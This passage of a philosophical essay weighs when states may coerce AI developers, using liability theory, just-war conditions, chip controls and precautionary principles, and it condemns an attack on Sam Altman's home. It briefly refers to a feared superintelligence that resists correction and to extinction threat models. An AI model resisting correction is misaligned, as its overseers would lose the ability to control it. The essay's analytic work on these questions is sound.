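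An AI system that killed everyone would wrong billions of living people, so this dispute does not decide whether its makers could be liable, though it may affect how much harm they are liable to. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and on Bowen and Goodrich's view that loss could add to a developer's liability. It could not if liability depends only on wronging people, because people who never exist cannot be wronged. Someone who thinks liability exists to enforce rights will reply that these people have no rights to enforce.

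Their condition can also protect developers. It makes wrongdoing necessary for liability, so a developer whose work is permissible all things considered is not liable at all. Wrongdoing is not sufficient, however, so people do not become liable to serious harm every time they act wrongly.

### Multiplying harm by responsibility

Saba Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, thinks that McMahan treats the careful driver too harshly. She bears very little responsibility, yet she loses her right to life. Bazargan proposes to scale liability down:

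liability = harm the person will cause unless stopped × degree of responsibility

The degree of responsibility runs from 0, for someone blown down a well by the wind, to 1, for someone fully to blame. As an illustration, Bazargan puts blameless risk-takers such as the driver between 0.05 and 0.1. If a driver at 0.05 is about to kill a pedestrian, she is liable only to what one could do to a person fully to blame for a harm one-twentieth as bad as death, perhaps a broken wrist. Killing her to save the pedestrian may still be justified as the lesser evil, because she bears some responsibility and he bears none. But killing her exceeds her liability, so her estate is owed compensation for the excess.

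High stakes can outweigh low responsibility. Suppose a woman transports explosives, takes every reasonable precaution and has an accident that threatens 20 lives. If she is 5% responsible, her liability is 0.05 × 20, or one death, and Bazargan accepts that she is liable to lethal force.

Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 expected deaths. If her responsibility is 0.1, her liability is 0.8 of a life. The state could treat her as fully to blame for a harm almost as bad as killing someone, which might justify years in custody or worse.

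This result depends on a change to Bazargan's formula, which multiplies the harm that a person *will* cause unless stopped, not the harm that she might cause. The engineer's work will lead either to 8 billion deaths, in which case her liability is 800 million lives, or to none, in which case it is zero. The figure of 0.8 is the average of these two liabilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the odds are almost a billion to one that her liability is zero. The woman with the explosives differs because her accident has already happened.

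A state never knows the future and has to act on probabilities. This supports the calculation as a lesser-evil justification for coercion, under which the engineer keeps her right not to be coerced. McMahan gives a reason to distinguish this from liability, which would mean that she had lost the right. In his example, two careful drivers take the same risk, and one loses control and threatens the other. Most people think that only the driver who lost control is liable, so imposing a risk is not enough to make someone liable.

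It is also unclear whether the engineer's responsibility is 0.1. Bazargan holds that people bear no responsibility for a risk they reasonably believe has virtually no chance of coming about, and a one-in-a-billion risk seems to qualify. The engineer's liability would then be zero. But Bazargan also notes that a risk can look negligible under one description and not under another. The engineer's day could be described as "building frontier AI", which may carry a serious risk, or as "fixing a memory fault on Tuesday", which does not.

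The calculation is also extremely sensitive to her marginal risk, which nobody can measure. If that risk is one in a trillion, her liability is less than a thousandth of a life, but if it is one in a million, her liability is 800 lives. With 8 billion lives at stake, even an electrician who wires a data centre could count as liable to lethal force. This is a good reason to think that the expected-value version of the formula fails at extreme stakes, rather than that the engineer and the electrician have lost their rights.

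A more modest part of Bazargan's proposal survives: less responsible people are liable to less severe harm. Bazargan says this holds even if nobody can put numbers on harm or responsibility. If an AI system really were about to kill people, an engineer might be liable to a short suspension and an executive to a long ban.

### Many small contributors

Thousands of people help to build a frontier model, and most could say their own part was too small to matter. Several philosophers argue similarly that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed.

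The usual reply is a case called Bathtub, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. A man holds a victim down in a bath and offers $20 to anyone who helps drown the victim. Each of 110 helpers pours in one litre of water, and 100 litres are enough. No single helper makes a difference, but it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if he has no other way to escape.

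Bazargan explains such cases by the helpers' shared purpose. If twenty people conspire to push a boulder onto someone, each can be fully responsible for the death, no matter how many others join in and even if fewer could have moved it. If people act separately, and each makes only a marginal contribution to a harm that would have happened anyway, each may be responsible only for their own part.

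Unlike the people around the bath, who share the aim of killing someone, colleagues at an AI company share the aim of building a capable system. If staff knowingly join a project that is reckless or defies a justified ban, their shared purpose is itself wrong, and having a small role does little to excuse them. If they reasonably believe the project is safe and useful, joining it does not make each of them responsible for everything that follows. The objection therefore holds for most ordinary staff, but not for those who knew the project was reckless or defied a justified ban when they joined.

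The number of people affected matters differently for the culpable and the blameless. Ferzan holds that a defender may use force against as many culpable attackers as necessary. But it seems wrong to kill several careful drivers to save one pedestrian. On Bazargan's account, each driver would suffer more harm than she is liable to, and these wrongs add up. A state therefore need not consider how many people it is stopping when it stops five reckless executives. If it restricts fifty thousand careful engineers, it must add up the burdens that exceed what each is liable to, and compensate them for the excess.

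McMahan has argued that when a harm cannot be divided among people, the person most responsible should bear it. This is a reason to act against the people who direct a project before those who maintain its computers.

### Work that was legal at the time

Developers can also object that they obeyed the law. But McMahan argues that someone who takes a socially permitted risk may be liable if it goes wrong, even if they took all due care. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) supports this view with the example of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. The walker acts permissibly, but he still owes the owner for the broken window and the bandages.

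The example supports less than developers' critics might want. It shows that people may have to pay for damage they were right to cause, but not that they may lose their freedom or their profession. The walker also knew that he was using someone else's property.

The objection is strongest against penalties for past work and weakest against orders to stop, which a state can issue without treating earlier work as an offence. Burri's condition about shared knowledge explains the difference. People can plan their lives only if they know in advance what consequences their choices may have. An engineer who worked lawfully last year had no warning, but she does have warning if she continues after a new rule requires her to stop.

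### Research that benefits people

AI research may lead to new medicines and save lives, so developers might compare themselves with an ambulance driver. McMahan considers one who loses control of her ambulance through no fault of her own on the way to an accident. Many people are reluctant to say she is liable, but McMahan thinks she is, because reaching the accident would not justify killing a pedestrian. He also doubts that anyone could draw a line between her and a parent taking a child to the doctor, or someone taking a sick dog to the vet.

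Bazargan disagrees about the ambulance, arguing that everyone is better off in a society with ambulances and so can be taken to have accepted the risk they bring. On this view, the pedestrian shares enough of the responsibility that a bystander may not kill the driver to save the pedestrian. Bazargan thinks ordinary driving is different, partly because public transport could meet the same needs with less risk.

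Frontier AI is more like ordinary driving if slower development or more specialised systems could provide most of the same benefits. Using today's AI tools does not imply that a person accepts a risk of extinction from future systems. The benefits must also come from the dangerous work itself, so a safe model that finds new drugs does not justify a reckless training run at another company.

How far the benefits protect a developer depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a project would save a million lives. If it raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 8, and the project looks easy to justify. If it raises the chance by 1%, the expected number is 80 million, far too many for saving a million lives to justify. McMahan, Bowen and Goodrich all hold that a person who acts with a sound justification is not liable, so two people who accept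 the same theory may disagree about liability because they disagree about the probability.

### People who have not yet done anything dangerous

A doctoral student who might one day discover how to build a superintelligence is not liable to coercion now. McMahan (2018) explains why in *Moral Liability to ‘Crime-Preventing Neurointervention’*, an essay on medical treatment for sex offenders. A convicted child molester who is likely to offend again has, by his own actions, forced others to choose between harming him and leaving children in danger. He is therefore liable to reasonable measures to stop him. McMahan then imagines an infallible test that identifies a small boy as a future molester. Even certainty about what the boy will do does not make him liable, because he has not done anything yet. If restraining him when he is older could be justified at all, it would have to be on other grounds,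 such as preventing a greater evil.

The student has a stronger case than the boy, because nobody has an infallible test for future AI researchers. Higher stakes do not change this. They may make it easier to justify restricting her, but only as a lesser evil.

It is harder to say when preparation makes someone liable. Under Ferzan's definition, an attacker can become liable by forming an intention to kill. McMahan admits in his earlier paper that he cannot find a principled line between a present attempt, a plan for the future and a plan that depends on something else happening. A researcher who has recruited staff and bought chips for a forbidden training run has at least begun to act, unlike one who has only told friends that such a run would be interesting.

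A state may also not be justified in restraining one developer to deter others. McMahan doubts that people are liable to harm as a way of deterring others unless they are partly responsible for what those others would do, though he notes that philosophers still dispute this.

Some milder measures may be justified even if no one has lost a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victor Tadros thinks that people can be liable to a burden simply because they have a duty to bear it. Taxpayers, for example, owe part of their income without having done anything wrong. Similarly, a state might require everyone who works with dangerous models to accept a background check or report accidents, as their share of the burden of keeping others safe. This reasoning would not justify banning one student from the field because she seemed unusually likely to succeed.

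## When is coercion necessary and proportionate?

A person who has lost the right not to suffer one harm can still object to a greater one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower. Angela is in the wrong, but killing her would be disproportionate, so Victoria has to put up with the slap.

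The most developed limits on defensive harm come from just-war theory, which covers when states may go to war and how they may fight. It requires a just cause, legitimate authority, last resort, a reasonable prospect of success, and proportionality. Suspending an engineer, like going to war, harms some people to protect others, so each condition has a counterpart in such measures.

### Cause and authority

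According to Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, war is so destructive that traditional theory accepts only two causes for it: defending one's own state or an ally, and stopping atrocities abroad. Suspending a developer's licence does far less damage, so a smaller threat can justify it. But the threat to other people must be real, and the developer's work must be part of it.

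Preventing an AI catastrophe is a just cause for anyone who thinks the danger is more than negligible. Keeping a national lead in AI is not a defensive cause, so China's exit controls fail the just-cause condition, though something else might justify them. McMahan and Robert McKim argued in 1993 that benefits such as economic growth cannot make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. Lazar thinks they are probably right in practice but not in principle, because economic growth also saves lives.

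Authority is the right to act on the public's behalf. Lazar holds that the institutions of a constitutional democracy should ideally authorise a war, and that fighting without authorisation is a further wrong, which the war's benefits must outweigh. A coercive measure against an individual therefore needs a law passed by a legislature and an official who stays within it. An employer who keeps a researcher's passport because a ministry hinted at it has no such authority.

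It is harder to say who has authority over foreigners. A researcher in Iceland might endanger people in Canada, but Icelanders never authorised Canadian officials to govern their work. A treaty could supply that authority if Iceland's parliament approved it.

### Imminent and distant threats

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan distinguishes pre-emption, which is force against an imminent attack, from prevention, which is force against a threat that is not imminent. Arresting a team the night before a forbidden training run would be pre-emption. Forbidding a doctoral student's project because it might help somebody build a dangerous system in ten years would be prevention.

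Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, allows a state to strike first if an enemy has shown that it intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He does not allow an attack merely because a rival is growing stronger. AI developers rarely intend to harm anyone, so most could meet the first requirement only if an intention to do something dangerous, such as starting a forbidden training run, were enough.

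McMahan doubts that imminence matters in itself. All defence is against harm that has not happened yet, and even a man in the middle of an attack might faint or repent. An imminent attack matters mainly as evidence that harm is likely. In his example, a patient knows that an illness will completely paralyse her in about a week. An enemy has told her that he will kill her then, and she has found the plan in his diary. The police do not believe her, and she has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks it is permissible for her to kill him now, because she will be unable to defend herself later.

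People who expect a superintelligence to resist correction think humanity is in the patient's position, because it can act before such a system exists but not afterwards. McMahan lists three conditions under which many people would accept a preventive war: there is compelling evidence of a future attack, defence would be impossible or much harder later, and peaceful means have failed or probably would. The second may well be true of superintelligence, but experts disagree about the first. This is the weak point in the comparison, since in the patient's case the diary provides the evidence.

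The patient may also act because the police have failed her. A state can't use that justification, since it commands the police and the regulators. It can inspect, warn and seize equipment long before it needs to detain anyone.

McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but is very rarely justifiable in practice. One reason, which he attributes to Walzer, is that states that accept preventive war will start wars they wrongly believe, or merely claim, to be necessary. Another is that the argument for a preventive war can apply equally to the state that makes it. The American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 by citing Iraq's weapons, record of aggression and threats, and critics replied that the United States also had all three. Similarly, if American officials may detain a visiting Chinese researcher because her work could become dangerous in a few years, Chinese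 officials may detain a visiting American researcher for the same reason.

Legislators can avoid pure prevention by criminalizing certain preparations, as conspiracy laws do. McMahan thinks such laws support the principle that people must do something wrong before the state may punish them. But a legislature can also define preparation so broadly that it covers people with no dangerous plan, as the British draft does with its offence of "facilitating" superintelligence.

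### Chip controls as the milder option

Proportionality compares a measure with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with every other option that might work. A milder option rules out a harsher one if it is at least as likely to succeed. If the milder option is less likely to succeed, Lazar says, one has to weigh the harm it avoids against the extra danger. In an example from the entry on self-defence, killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim. Killing him seems necessary if breaking his arm has only a 10% chance of saving the victim, but perhaps not if it has a 70% chance.

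Controlling chips is the obvious milder alternative to coercing individual developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that frontier companies spend a large share of their budgets on computing power because more of it reliably produces more capable models and lets researchers test more ideas. A state can therefore slow both a company's training and its research by limiting its chips, without taking away any engineer's passport.

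The best evidence that chip controls would not be enough comes from MIRI. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the first main stage of training, used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many computing operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had. A limit of eight H100s, a high-end AI chip, would still have allowed about half of the improvements. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, used one machine with eight older chips. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 advanced chips without monitoring, so its chip limits alone would leave room for much of this research.

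The study could understate or overstate how much hardware innovations require. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, leaving out failed attempts and later full-scale tests, so the true requirements may be higher. But researchers with fewer chips would probably learn to use them more efficiently. The hardware used for a typical innovation was roughly doubling every year. If that trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and chip limits will slow research more than they would have in the past.

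An idea that works on eight chips is not yet a dangerous system. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so people who want to push the frontier still need a big cluster, which is easier to detect. However, Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that today takes 10^24 operations to train, the treaty's upper limit, would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The treaty does not restrict training runs below 10^22 operations. States would have to keep tightening their chip controls or find a way to slow the research as well.

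A state can try to slow research by other means before it arrests anyone. Barnett recommends combining chip limits with other approaches, such as legal frameworks. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a research ban, many of which apply to companies or machines. Full-time inspectors could work inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could search a company's code for forbidden experiments. Staff would have less privacy at work, but the state would not have to accuse any of them.

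These options cannot reach a researcher with a few chips and no employer. Scher expects such people to make progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if at all. Individual measures are therefore most necessary against the people probably least likely to cause a catastrophe.

Sometimes a state lacks a milder option because of its own earlier choices. Suppose a victim destroys his stun gun and can then stop an attacker only by shooting him dead. Killing the attacker hardly seems necessary, because the victim himself destroyed the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonas Haeg's view that a defender's past choices matter if the attacker is blameless, but not if the attacker is culpable. A government might let unregistered chips spread for ten years and then claim that prison was its only remaining option. On Haeg's view, this neglect would weaken its case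 for imprisoning a careful engineer but not a reckless executive.

### Whether stopping one person changes anything

A measure has no prospect of success if somebody else takes over the work. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (13 April 2026), MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky argues that this is what normally happens in AI. He argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him, and if Google stopped all its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If the person who was going to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it, infers that closing 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

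This argument counts as much against a government that arrests five of its own engineers as against a private attacker. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a ban on data centres in one country would not protect its people from a superintelligence built in another. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's management is worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees are better, but that the law should treat them all the same.

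The argument is much weaker against punishing someone under a ban that applies everywhere, because the punishment could then discourage others from taking that person's place. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner wrongfully, but only one rifle has real bullets, and none of the men knows which. If the prisoner shoots any one of them, the rest will run away. Shooting a man with a harmless rifle seems hardly worse than shooting the man with the bullets. Although the man with the harmless rifle was contributing nothing, stopping him saves the prisoner. Since all five men believed they might be killing someone, the example supports harsh measures only against people who knowingly join a forbidden project.

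A universal ban would also make researchers harder to replace. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people can help advance the frontier, and guesses that a ban would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If 20,000 people do this work now, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000. Losing one of those people would matter more than losing one of 20,000, and fewer candidates would want the vacancy. Scher calls the estimate speculative, but if it is roughly right, individual measures work best once a general law has driven most people out of the field.

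Yudkowsky also gives little weight to a delay of a few months. Such a delay could be very valuable if governments used it to agree on a treaty, but harmful if it let a less careful company take the lead. A state that restricts a researcher to gain time should therefore be able to explain what it intends the delay to achieve.

### When AI does the research

AI agents can now do part of a missing researcher's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks it assigned them without human help, up from 23% in March. The results varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding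 tasks for inference (running a trained model).

The 46% figure does not mean that agents could replace 46% of researchers. People still decide what needs to be done, and OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* made a similar point about another of the company's figures, which showed how much work staff were handing to agents but not how many researchers those agents could replace.

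The evidence may also go out of date before a case reaches court. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

An engineer who mostly watches training runs does work that AI agents already do well, so losing her would barely slow a project. A director who chooses what the agents work on is harder to replace, at least for now. A state that can act against only a few people therefore has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to start with those who direct the research.

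Automation also strengthens the case for chip controls, because AI agents need chips too. Scher notes that automation has mixed effects on enforcement. AI systems are easy to copy, and inspectors would struggle to find small ones running on home computers. But monitoring an AI system closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person. If a state could reliably stop AI agents, it would have less reason to restrict engineers.

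### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody had authorised the attacker to act for the public, and Altman could not have avoided the danger by obeying a law. Some philosophers think people may use force to protect individual rights without a state's permission, but only when force is necessary. Opponents of AI were free to campaign, vote and go to court instead.

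The attack had no prospect of success either, because AI development would have continued without Altman. Yudkowsky argues that violence also damages the campaign against superintelligence by frightening and offending the public. But the attack would have been wrong even if Altman had been irreplaceable, because he has a right not to be attacked, and he does not lose it because a stranger predicts catastrophe. An attack on a home also endangers relatives and neighbours who may have nothing to do with AI.

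Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's leaders were begging their supporters not to be violent, and that Altman should have nothing to fear beyond the law. According to hearsay from a commenter on the essay, two campaign groups, Stop AI and Pause AI, had rejected the attacker's open interest in violence.

Yudkowsky defends state force on the ground that people can predict it and avoid it by obeying the law. The British draft's emergency directions do not meet this standard, because a developer can receive one despite obeying every rule.

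### Narrow and wide proportionality

A measure can be necessary and likely to work and still do too much harm. *Narrow proportionality* limits the harm that a state may do to people who are liable to some harm, and *wide proportionality* limits the harm it may do to everyone else. Suppose the victim of an attack throws a grenade that injures both the attacker and a bystander. The attacker's injuries count under the narrow limit and the bystander's under the wide one. The wide limit is much stricter. The victim may hurt the attacker more than the attacker would have hurt him, but he may hurt the bystander only to prevent a considerably greater harm.

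If a state freezes a reckless executive's bank account, his own losses fall under the narrow limit, while those of his children and of employees who knew nothing about the project fall under the wide one. The freeze may be fair to the executive and still be unjustified because of the harm to his children and those employees.

Philosophers disagree about whether an excuse lowers the narrow limit. McMahan and others think that people who are less to blame are liable to less harm. Quong compares two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of them under mild pressure from others, and finds it implausible that a defender may use more force against one than the other. On McMahan's view, an engineer whose manager pressed her to break a ban is liable to less harm than one who volunteered. On Quong's view, the limit is the same for both engineers because it depends on the importance of the rights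 they threaten.

The purpose of the harm may also matter. Many philosophers think harming someone as a means to an end is harder to justify than harming them to stop a threat they pose. This is another reason to doubt that an engineer who is liable to suspension is also liable to an equally severe penalty meant to frighten her colleagues.

For people who are not liable, the main calculation is how much the measure reduces the expected harm:

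expected benefit = (probability of catastrophe without the measure − probability with it) × harm of the catastrophe

Suppose a measure against a developer would remove a thousandth of the risk of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, someone who puts the risk at 10% would expect the measure to save 800,000 lives, and someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect it to save 8,000. Taken at face value, either number could justify severe treatment of one innocent person. But if others would fully replace the developer's work, the measure would remove none of the risk, and its expected benefit would be zero on both estimates. With so many lives at stake, people who disagree a hundredfold about the probability of extinction may still agree about a measure if they agree on how much of the risk it would remove.

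The expected benefit can also be negative. Researchers who fear prison may hide accidents or move to a country with weaker rules. Lazar warns that people considering war almost always overestimate its chance of success and overlook its unintended consequences. Officials who have just discovered a dangerous project could easily make the same mistakes.

### Three measures against one engineer

Suppose a ban on certain AI research is in force, and everyone who trains large models needs a licence. Inspectors find that a company has kept a forbidden project going for three months and shut down its computers. Nina Holt, an employee who left university two years ago, monitored the training runs. She knew about the ban. Her manager falsely told her that the company's lawyers had approved the project, and she did not check.

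The regulator first suspends Holt's licence for six months. A credible danger would give it just cause, and the licensing law gives it authority. Necessity is less clear, because closing the cluster has already stopped the project. The suspension needs a further purpose, such as preventing the team from starting again elsewhere while inspectors investigate. The investigation may take a few weeks, so the regulator should review the suspension regularly and end it early if it can. Holt loses some income and experience, which is a modest burden for someone who knew about the ban and didn't check. If the investigation shows that the work was lawful, the state should compensate her.

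A laboratory abroad then offers Holt a job, and the government takes away her passport for a year. This travel ban is much milder than prison, but it probably fails on prospect of success. If the other country also bans the work she is forbidden to do, its authorities can stop her from doing it there. If it does not, the laboratory can hire someone else or give the work to agents, and Holt could advise it from home over the internet. The travel ban would be easier to justify if she were one of the few people who understood the forbidden method and a secret project abroad needed her, but nothing about her job suggests that she is one of those people.

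Finally, a prosecutor asks for a ten-year prison sentence. This isn't necessary to stop Holt from doing dangerous work, because the cluster is closed, she has no licence, and agents already do most tasks like hers. The sentence might deter other engineers, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who reviewed the research on deterrence in 2013, found that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. More frequent inspections would probably achieve more, without imprisoning Holt for ten years. The prosecutor can still argue that she deserves some punishment, but must then prove her guilt and show that the sentence fits what she did.

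A higher probability of catastrophe strengthens the case for closing the cluster quickly and keeping the manager away from such projects. It barely strengthens the case for a ten-year sentence, because imprisoning Holt for that long protects nobody if the project can't restart or can restart without her. If she were the only person who could rebuild it, confining her could protect people until someone else worked out how, but a judge could not know how long that would take.

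## How much can precaution justify when the danger is uncertain?

A state needs a probability of catastrophe to work out the expected benefit of a coercive measure, and experts disagree widely about that probability. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting against serious harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. It comes from environmental policy, where regulators had often waited too long to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

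### Weak and strong versions

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is not a reason to put off precautions. The Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement of 1992, applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A minister who accepts the weak version can't dismiss AI risk merely because nobody has proved it. But this version doesn't specify which precautions to take, so she can't cite it as a reason to imprison anyone.

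Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, a threat of harm is itself a reason to act. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on the best-known wording, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It requires precautions even when the link between cause and effect is not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity. Drug companies already carry a similar burden before they can sell a medicine. But if a state applied the rule to individuals, a researcher might lose her passport unless she could prove that her work was harmless, whereas in a criminal trial the state must prove its case.

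The Wingspread Statement also requires an open process that includes the people affected and considers every alternative, including no action. Anyone who cites the strong version of the precautionary principle to defend secret orders against researchers is ignoring these requirements.

### Three narrower versions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from a rule known as maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule is too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin must take the first option to avoid a loss of one point, even if good conditions are 99% likely. In a 2006 paper, Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports:

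- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities, but the condition about gains is much harder to meet, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what faster AI research could achieve. Coercion also can't guarantee a minimum outcome if a secret project might succeed anyway.

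Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such conditions make the decision easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks, most decision rules will favour it, and the case reveals little about what to do when the precaution has serious drawbacks or might fail. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that no single rule can capture precaution.

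The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear*, rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because precautions create dangers of their own. He proposes a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, mainly those to which regulators cannot assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should guard against the worst outcomes while paying close attention to what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. Human extinction is clearly serious enough to qualify, but a state that follows Sunstein must also count the harm its precautions do to researchers.

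Steel keeps a general principle but makes its parts adjustable. Each version combines a level of evidence, a type of harm and a precaution. One version might ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. Another might require some scientific evidence of the harm before replacing the activity with a safer one where feasible. Steel also requires proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* means the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test.

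### The argument for coercing developers

Applied to AI developers, the precautionary argument has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. The coercive measure would lower that probability.
4. The cost of the measure is bearable.

Extinction is irreversible, whereas a government that has coerced too many people can release them and repeal the law. Critics can answer that coercion also does permanent harm. Nobody can give a prisoner back ten years, and during a pause lasting decades, people may die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. These are serious losses, but unlike extinction, they would leave survivors who could learn from the mistake.

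Scher and colleagues also reject the objection that governments can wait for clearer warnings, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures. If they are right, governments that use some coercion now could avoid having to use more later.

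The premise about probability needs a threshold, because people can imagine any number of disasters. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster argues that a scenario must reach a minimal level of plausibility before it warrants precautions, and notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik thinks scientific arguments, such as analogies and precedents, can make a threat plausible even if nobody can estimate its probability.

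AI catastrophe probably passes this test. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of those who responded, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously, though a survey of opinion can't show that the danger is real.

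Some defenders of precaution would give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas. John Harris and Søren Holm object that this would distort people's beliefs over time. It seems better to forecast without this bias and then ask how much evidence each decision needs, given how much harm a mistake would do. The same evidence might justify suspending a licence for six weeks but not holding someone for a year. Steel describes a similar argument about how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a hypothesis.

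Whether coercion lowers the risk depends partly on who else continues the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China and the United States paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

Coercion may also fail altogether, which creates a problem for maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. The example uses a number to rate how bad each outcome is.

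| Choice | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of adding iron is −17, so someone who follows maximin does nothing. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. Adding iron falls short by at most 5, and doing nothing by at most 7, so someone who follows this rule adds the iron.

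The worst outcome of coercing developers is that the state imprisons researchers and the catastrophe happens anyway, which is slightly worse than the catastrophe alone. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would therefore reject any coercion that might fail, however little harm it did and however likely it was to succeed. That seems a better reason to doubt maximin than to give up coercion. But supporters of coercion can't justify it by the worst case alone, because the worst case with coercion may be worse than the worst case without it.

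Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They try to limit the harm by permitting specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But a loss that society can bear on average may still ruin a few people. Although the state can compensate an engineer for a lost salary, it can hardly do so for years in prison.

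Precaution would also do more harm to civil liberties if dangerous research became possible on home computers. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technologies would destroy civilisation unless governments could watch almost everyone. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think such monitoring would be morally undesirable. They argue for restricting research now partly to keep these computers from becoming dangerous.

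### When the precaution is itself dangerous

Suppose a government adopts a strong rule that it must forbid anything that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. AI development might cause human extinction, so the government must forbid it. To enforce the ban, officials need powers to search computers, watch researchers and imprison people who refuse to stop. A future leader might use those powers to silence opponents, end free elections and rule permanently. That would also be an irreversible catastrophe, so the rule forbids the powers needed to enforce the ban it requires.

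This is the consistency objection. Steel treats it as half of a dilemma that critics pose for the precautionary principle. They argue that strong versions contradict themselves and that weak versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

A threshold of evidence doesn't remove the contradiction if tyranny and AI catastrophe both pass it. Governments have often abused emergency powers, so a threshold high enough to exclude tyranny might exclude AI catastrophe as well. No AI has ever caused human extinction, so critics who reject the tyranny argument because no tyranny has ever been permanent would have to reject the extinction argument for the same reason.

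Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it addresses. On this view, the growth of resistant bacteria wouldn't count against surgeons prescribing antibiotics to prevent infection. But Steel argues that doctors have no good reason to ignore a serious side effect. Similarly, a government can't ignore the risk of tyranny just because its law is about AI.

Others appeal to the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel points out that this idea counts against regulation, because a government acts when it passes and enforces a law. The state causes harm if its officials abuse a power to detain researchers, whereas letting a private company cause a catastrophe is a failure to prevent harm.

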